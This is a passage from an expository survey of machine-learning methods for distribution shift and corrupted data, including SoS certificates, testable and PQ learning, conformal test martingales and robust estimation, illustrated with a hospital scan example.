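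Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an SoS proof of the bound exists without writing down the squares. If there were no such proof, some pseudoexpectation would violate the bound, so they show that no pseudoexpectation does. A theorem by Michel Talagrand says that the expected maximum of a set of linear functions is at most a constant factor larger for subgaussian data than for Gaussian data. The m-th moment is not linear in the data, so they add a variable for each data point and use Hölder's inequality to rewrite the moment in a linear form. They can then replace the subgaussian data with Gaussian data, for which certificates were already known.

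As a result, the hospital doesn't have to assume that its proteins are independent or Gaussian. For general subgaussian data, the best earlier polynomial-time algorithms estimated the mean with an error of order √ε, and the theorem reduces this to ε^(1 − 1/t) for any fixed t. It also extends the results on regression, list-decoding and clustering to such data. The theorem doesn't cover distributions with heavier tails, such as the Laplace distribution. In October 2024, nobody knew whether all distributions with such tails have certified fourth moments.

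### Certificates as testers

A certificate can also replace the comparison of moments in testable learning. Koehler and Wu sketch the procedure in an appendix to their December 2025 paper:

1. Collect a sample whose size is polynomial in d^m and 1/ε, where ε is now the permitted excess error.
2. Use semidefinite programming to look for an SoS proof that the sample's m-th moment is below a set limit in every direction. If there is none, reject the data.
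3. Otherwise, learn a classifier by polynomial regression of degree m, as after a moment test.

Completeness follows from the work of Diakonikolas and colleagues, who also bound the average of the smallest certifiable limit for a subgaussian sample. If the tester sets its limit at 20 times this average, Markov's inequality implies that it wrongly rejects at most 5% of such samples. For soundness, the certificate guarantees that an accepted sample's moments are bounded. If these bounds ensure that some polynomial is close to the best hypothesis on the sample, the regression will find a polynomial that does about as well as that hypothesis.

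Testers that compare moments with their Gaussian values require the two to be nearly equal, whereas a certificate only sets an upper limit on the moments. Suppose again that 1% of otherwise Gaussian readings equal 5. The fourth moment rises from 3 to about 9, which is still below a limit of 20 times the Gaussian value, or 60. But the eighth moment rises to about 4,000, which exceeds the corresponding limit of 2,100, so a test of degree 8 would still reject the data unless the hospital allowed for a larger scale s.

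A certified sample doesn't prove that the population is subgaussian. If one patient in a million has a reading of 1,000, the population's fourth moment is at least a million, but a sample of 10,000 patients has a 1% chance of including such a reading. Koehler and Wu point out that the classifier should still work. Such rare patients hardly affect its error rate.

The procedure requires low-degree polynomials to approximate the hypotheses on every subgaussian distribution with the given scale. A sharp cutoff fails this condition because, for any fixed degree, some such distribution puts so many readings near the cutoff that no polynomial of that degree approximates it well enough. Koehler and Wu's approximation theorems cover smoother functions, as well as a weaker benchmark in which the learner competes with the best hypothesis after small random changes to each patient's measurements. A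 full proof would also have to show that bounds on the moments up to order m are enough, since the approximation theorems assume a subgaussian distribution and the certificate doesn't bound higher moments.

SoS certificates had served as testers before. Goel and colleagues mention an earlier tester-learner for halfspaces that relies partly on a hypercontractivity test from the SoS literature. They note that it, too, can reject distributions that are a tiny statistical distance from the assumed one.

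### Discarding training data versus abstaining

Robust regression gives forged records little influence on the fitted function, but the hospital then uses that function to make a prediction for every new patient, even one whose readings are unlike any in the training data. None of the SoS methods above includes a rule for abstaining.

A moment certificate alone doesn't supply an abstention rule, because the hospital also needs to know which directions matter. If the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction, then in any fixed direction, at most 3/5⁴, or about 0.5%, of patients lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. But with 1,000 independent measurements, a rule that abstains on any patient who lies that far out in some direction would abstain on practically everybody, since a typical patient is about √1000 ≈ 32 standard deviations from the mean in the direction of their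 own readings.

The filter that Goel and colleagues use for PQ learning finds inputs to abstain on by comparing a batch of test inputs with inputs from P. It searches for a polynomial p whose average square is too large on Q. An eigenvalue calculation finds the worst such polynomial without an SoS program, because the average is a quadratic function of p's coefficients. The filter adapts a method for removing outliers from corrupted training data. In that method, the removed region only determines which records to discard, but in PQ learning it also determines which future patients the model abstains on.

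Suppose that, after filtering, the average of p² over the answered part of Q is at most B times its average over P for every polynomial p of degree 2. Let M_P and M_Q be the matrices of averages of all products of four measurements, taken over P and over the answered part of Q. Then B·M_P − M_Q has no negative eigenvalue, so B times the fourth moment of P in direction v, minus the fourth moment of the answered part of Q, is a sum of squares in v. If P is a standard Gaussian, this certifies that the inputs the classifier answers have a fourth moment of at most 3B in every direction.

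The converse fails, because a distribution can have certifiably bounded moments and still violate the filter's condition. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention a distribution that draws half its points from a Gaussian with variance 0.5 in every direction and half from one with variance 1.5. Its fourth moment is 3.75 in every direction, so it has a certificate almost as good as a standard Gaussian's. But if p is the squared length of the input minus d, and d = 1,000, the average of p² is about 250,000 for the mixture and 2,000 for the Gaussian. A filter with B = 10 would therefore find a violation.

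Unlike robust estimation, the filter can compare Q with clean inputs from P, so it works even if every test input is an outlier. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, Goel and colleagues guarantee that the average of p² on the answered part of Q is at most 200/α times its average on P. The filter abstains on at most α · TV(P, Q) + ε/2 of P, where ε is an accuracy parameter. With α = 0.5, a TV distance of 2% and ε = 1%, the limit is 1.5% of P.

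The same technique gives results for corrupted training data. Klivans and colleagues had shown that when an adversary changes a share η of both inputs and labels, their regression method yields classifiers with an error of order √η, if low-degree polynomials approximate the hypotheses well. Goel and colleagues use their filter to reduce this to order η for several classes, including halfspaces. For η = 1%, this lowers the error from 10% to 1%, ignoring constant factors. But they assume that the clean inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that the hypotheses have L2 sandwiching polynomials.

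These theorems connect filtering to both abstention and robust learning, but none of these papers derives a selective classifier from an SoS certificate alone. Iterative Chow Filtering, the later PQ method, also resembles outlier removal, but its guarantee comes from sandwiching polynomials and the classifier's error on P, not from an SoS proof.

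## What does each method assume about the data, and can the assumption be checked?

Every guarantee in the previous sections depends on conditions that the data may not meet. The table lists these conditions for nine methods. A "shared rule" means that labels depend on inputs in the same way in P and Q.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption about inputs | Assumption about labels | What it refuses | What it promises |
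|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | labeled held-out examples | new inputs come from the same distribution | same relation to inputs as before; noise allowed | single inputs | selective risk below a computed bound |
| Zero-error selective classifier | labeled examples | none for correctness; exchangeability for few abstentions | some hypothesis fits perfectly | single inputs | no wrong answers |
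| Split conformal prediction | labeled calibration examples | exchangeable with new inputs | exchangeable together with the inputs; noise allowed | single labels | average coverage of at least 1 − α |
| Weighted conformal prediction | labeled calibration examples and the density ratio | Q has no kind of input that P lacks | shared rule; noise allowed | single labels | average coverage of at least 1 − α on Q |
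| PQ learning | labeled P data, unlabeled Q data | none about Q; fast versions assume a known type of P | shared rule that some hypothesis fits well | single inputs | few errors on Q, few abstentions on P |
| Testable learning | labeled training data | a target distribution, which the tester checks; new inputs come from P | same relation to inputs as before; noise allowed | the whole training set | error close to that of the best hypothesis |
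| TDS learning | labeled P data, unlabeled Q data | a known type of P; none about Q | shared rule that some hypothesis fits well | the whole test distribution | few errors on Q after acceptance |
| Online abstention | the true label after every round | genuine inputs come from one distribution; an opponent may insert others | every label is correct and some hypothesis fits perfectly | single inputs | few mistakes, few wrong abstentions |
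| Robust sum-of-squares methods | training records, some forged | certified moment bounds; a limit on the forged share | forged outcomes count toward the same limit | data without a certificate | an estimate close to what clean records would give |

Some of these assumptions do little harm when false. At worst, the zero-error classifier abstains more often and a tester rejects the data. But if the new scans differ from the held-out ones, a program that uses a confidence threshold keeps answering while its error rate rises.

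### Moment conditions

Moment conditions are the easiest to check because a moment is an average that the hospital can compute from its records. The check covers only the sample, but that is enough for the proofs in testable learning.

Similar checks work for some assumptions about labels, such as Massart noise. If the test in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* accepts, the learned halfspace is provably nearly the best one for the data set, even if the examples were not independent draws. Acceptance does not prove that the labels have Massart noise.

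On Gaussian inputs, two halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the center disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°, so an angle of 9° means 5% disagreement. Part of the test certifies that nearly the same relation holds in the sample between the learned halfspace and every alternative. Checking the alternatives one by one would take time exponential in the number of measurements.

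A certificate can depend on an unchecked assumption. According to the same paper, an earlier algorithm finds sum-of-squares certificates that a halfspace is optimal, but they are valid only if the labels have the assumed noise.

### Betting against exchangeability

The hospital can find evidence against exchangeability with a conformal test martingale, which works like a series of bets. Each time a new scan gets its true label, the hospital computes a p-value. This is the share of scans so far, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high as the new scan's, with ties broken at random. If the scans are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The p-values are also independent, because the newest scan's rank carries no information about the order of the earlier ones.

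An imaginary player starts with $1 and bets that the p-values will be small. One simple rule multiplies the player's money by 1.5 − p after each p-value p. This factor is 1 on average if the scans are exchangeable, so the player can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the money has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. If a new scanner makes the p-values drop to about 0.1, the money grows by about 40% with each scan and passes $100 after 14 scans.

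The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at $100, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% no matter how long it keeps watching. But Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that p-values computed against one fixed calibration set depend on one another. So the hospital has to add each newly labeled scan to the set it compares later scans with.

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) applied such bets to USPS, a set of 9,298 images of handwritten digits. In an earlier test, a player's capital had grown from 1 to more than 10¹⁸, so the images are clearly not exchangeable in their original order. To find the cause, Vovk used separate players for two kinds of change. A player who bet on changes in how each digit looks ended with about 10¹⁰, and gained most of it on the images of the original test set. A player who bet on changes in how common the digits are ended with more than 10¹⁸.

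Data may not be exchangeable even if a player betting against exchangeability wins nothing. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) simulated 10,000 pairs of an input and a numerical label, then 10,000 more with different means. In the first 10,000 pairs, the input and label each had mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation was 1/2. When both means moved to 2, the player's capital rose above 10²⁵⁵. When the input's mean moved to 20 and the label's to 10, the player won nothing, even though the old and new data didn't overlap.

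The score in this simulation was the probability density of the label given the input. For any given input, the label had the same distribution before and after the means moved to 20 and 10, so the scores and p-values kept their distributions, and the prediction intervals kept their coverage and average width. A second score that measured the distance from the old means would have revealed the change.

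A missed change of this kind doesn't alter average coverage, but it can still hurt some patients. For example, if coverage rises for men and falls by the same amount for an equal number of women, the overall distribution of scores may not change. Szabadváry also warns that an attacker who knows the score and the original distribution might be able to design a change the test won't detect.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that the hospital can make its old scans exchangeable with one another by shuffling them. But shuffling has no effect on next year's scans, which are the ones the hospital needs predictions for.

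### Assumptions that need labels or trusted records

The assumption that P and Q share a rule is harder to check, because the hospital has no labels from Q. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) proves that unlabeled data can't be enough. If the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of any statistic computed from them alone, whatever has happened to the labels.

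Ginsberg and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels from deployment. But unlabeled data can't show that the relationship between inputs and labels stayed the same, even when the inputs have visibly changed. Suppose that 80% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients have a fever, and that flu rises from 10% to 50% of cases. The share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 50%, which looks like covariate shift. But the chance that a patient with a fever has flu also rises, from 31% to 80%, so a model trained on the old data will misdiagnose many patients with a fever.

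Robust methods assume a limit on the share of forged records, and no one can confirm that limit from the records alone. Suppose honest readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. By replacing about 20% of them, a forger can make the data look exactly like honest readings with a mean of 0.5. A hospital that sees such data can't tell whether a fifth of the records are forged or all are honest. If it assumes that at most 1% are forged, a robust method will estimate a mean close to 0.5, which may be wrong by half a standard deviation.

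The hospital could answer this question with trusted records. If it picks 299 records at random, compares them with laboratory reports that the forger could not access, and finds no forgery, it can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the records are forged.

### The methods on one problem

Suppose that 80% of the hospital's training scans are of kind A and 20% are of kind B. The model errs on 2% of A and 20% of B, for an overall error rate of 5.6%. The new scans are 50% A, 20% B and 30% a new kind, C, on which the model is wrong half the time. For 1,000 new scans, the methods would have these results:

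| Method | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without abstention | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Confidence threshold | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| PQ learner that abstains on C | 700 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Shift tester | 0 | 0 | none |
| Robust training | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The hospital chose its confidence threshold so that the model answers A and abstains on B, which gave a selective risk of 2% on the old scans. But the model is also confident on C, so it answers those too, and the selective risk rises to 20% on the new scans. The hospital cannot detect this increase from the answer rate, which is 80% on both the old and the new scans.

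Suppose the conformal sets contain the true label for 95% of A, 70% of B and 50% of C. Coverage is then 90% on the old population and 76.5% on the new one. Reweighting can't correct this drop, because C never occurs in P. If the hospital gives no sets for C, coverage on the remaining scans is 87.9%. Reweighting could then bring it back to 90%, since A and B both occur in P.

The PQ learner can find C because it compares the new scans with the old ones. It can abstain on C without adding any abstentions on P. The remaining errors are those the model already made on A and B, which amount to 5% of all new scans.

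That 5% is the result in this example, but the theory's guarantee is much weaker. The bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues depends on how well a single hypothesis fits both populations. Suppose the best one errs as often as the model on A and B but never on C. If the learner may abstain on 10% of P, the bound on errors is 5% + 10 · (5.6% + 5.6%), or 117%, which doesn't limit the errors because it exceeds 100%. If it may abstain on half of P, the bound is about 27%, which is still higher than the 20% from answering everything.

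No other algorithm could improve the guarantee much for every hypothesis class. At a noise level of 5.6%, Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound on abstentions and errors combined is about 8.4%. A PQ guarantee is much more useful when some hypothesis makes almost no errors on either population.

The shift tester rejects all 1,000 scans, so a doctor has to read 500 A scans on which the model is wrong only 2% of the time. A tolerant tester that must accept any shift up to a statistical distance of 30% would have to accept these scans. The hospital would then use the model on all of them and get 200 wrong.

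Robust training doesn't help, because nothing is wrong with the training data. If someone had forged some of the data, the model would have been worse on A and B, and a robust method could have prevented most of that damage. But neither robust training nor testable learning can teach the model about C.

### The same inputs with different labels

Now suppose the new scans are 80% A and 20% B, as in training, with no C, but a new medical guideline has reversed the correct label for a quarter of the A scans. The model used to get all of these right. They make up 20% of all scans, so its error rate rises from 5.6% to 25.6%.

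None of the methods that see only unlabeled new scans can notice:

- The confidence threshold still answers the A scans, and 27% of those answers are now wrong.
- The conformal sets look the same as before, but coverage may fall from 90% to as little as 70%.
- The PQ learner finds no kind of scan that is more common than before, so it has no reason to abstain and has an error rate of 25.6%.
- The TDS learner has to accept with high probability, because P and Q have the same inputs.

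The theorems about PQ and TDS learning are still true here, but their error bounds include λ, the lowest combined error on P and Q that a single hypothesis can achieve. Every hypothesis is wrong about each reversed scan under either the old guideline or the new one, so λ is at least 20%. The hospital can't compute λ without labels from the new population, so it doesn't know how weak its guarantee has become.

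A few labels are enough to notice a change this large. Suppose a doctor reads 50 random new scans under the new guideline, and the hospital raises an alarm if the model got at least eight wrong. The chance of an alarm is about 0.6% if the error rate is still 5.6%, and about 96% if it has risen to 25.6%. The hospital can also use these labels to bound the new error rate without assuming that the old rule still applies. It would need many more labels to catch a change that affects only 1% of scans.

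If labels keep arriving, the hospital can monitor the inputs and the labels separately. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) has one martingale that uses only inputs and another that also uses labels and adjusts for mild covariate shift by reweighting. The paper illustrates the method with simulated data on sepsis risk, where the patient's age is the only input.

When the patients became somewhat younger, the input martingale detected the shift, while the martingale that used labels adapted and raised no alarm. When the patients were much older than those in the training data, reweighting was no longer enough and the method raised an alarm. In a third simulation, a new microbe made sepsis more severe in children while the age distribution stayed the same. Only the martingale that used labels raised an alarm, which indicated that the relation between age and risk had changed.
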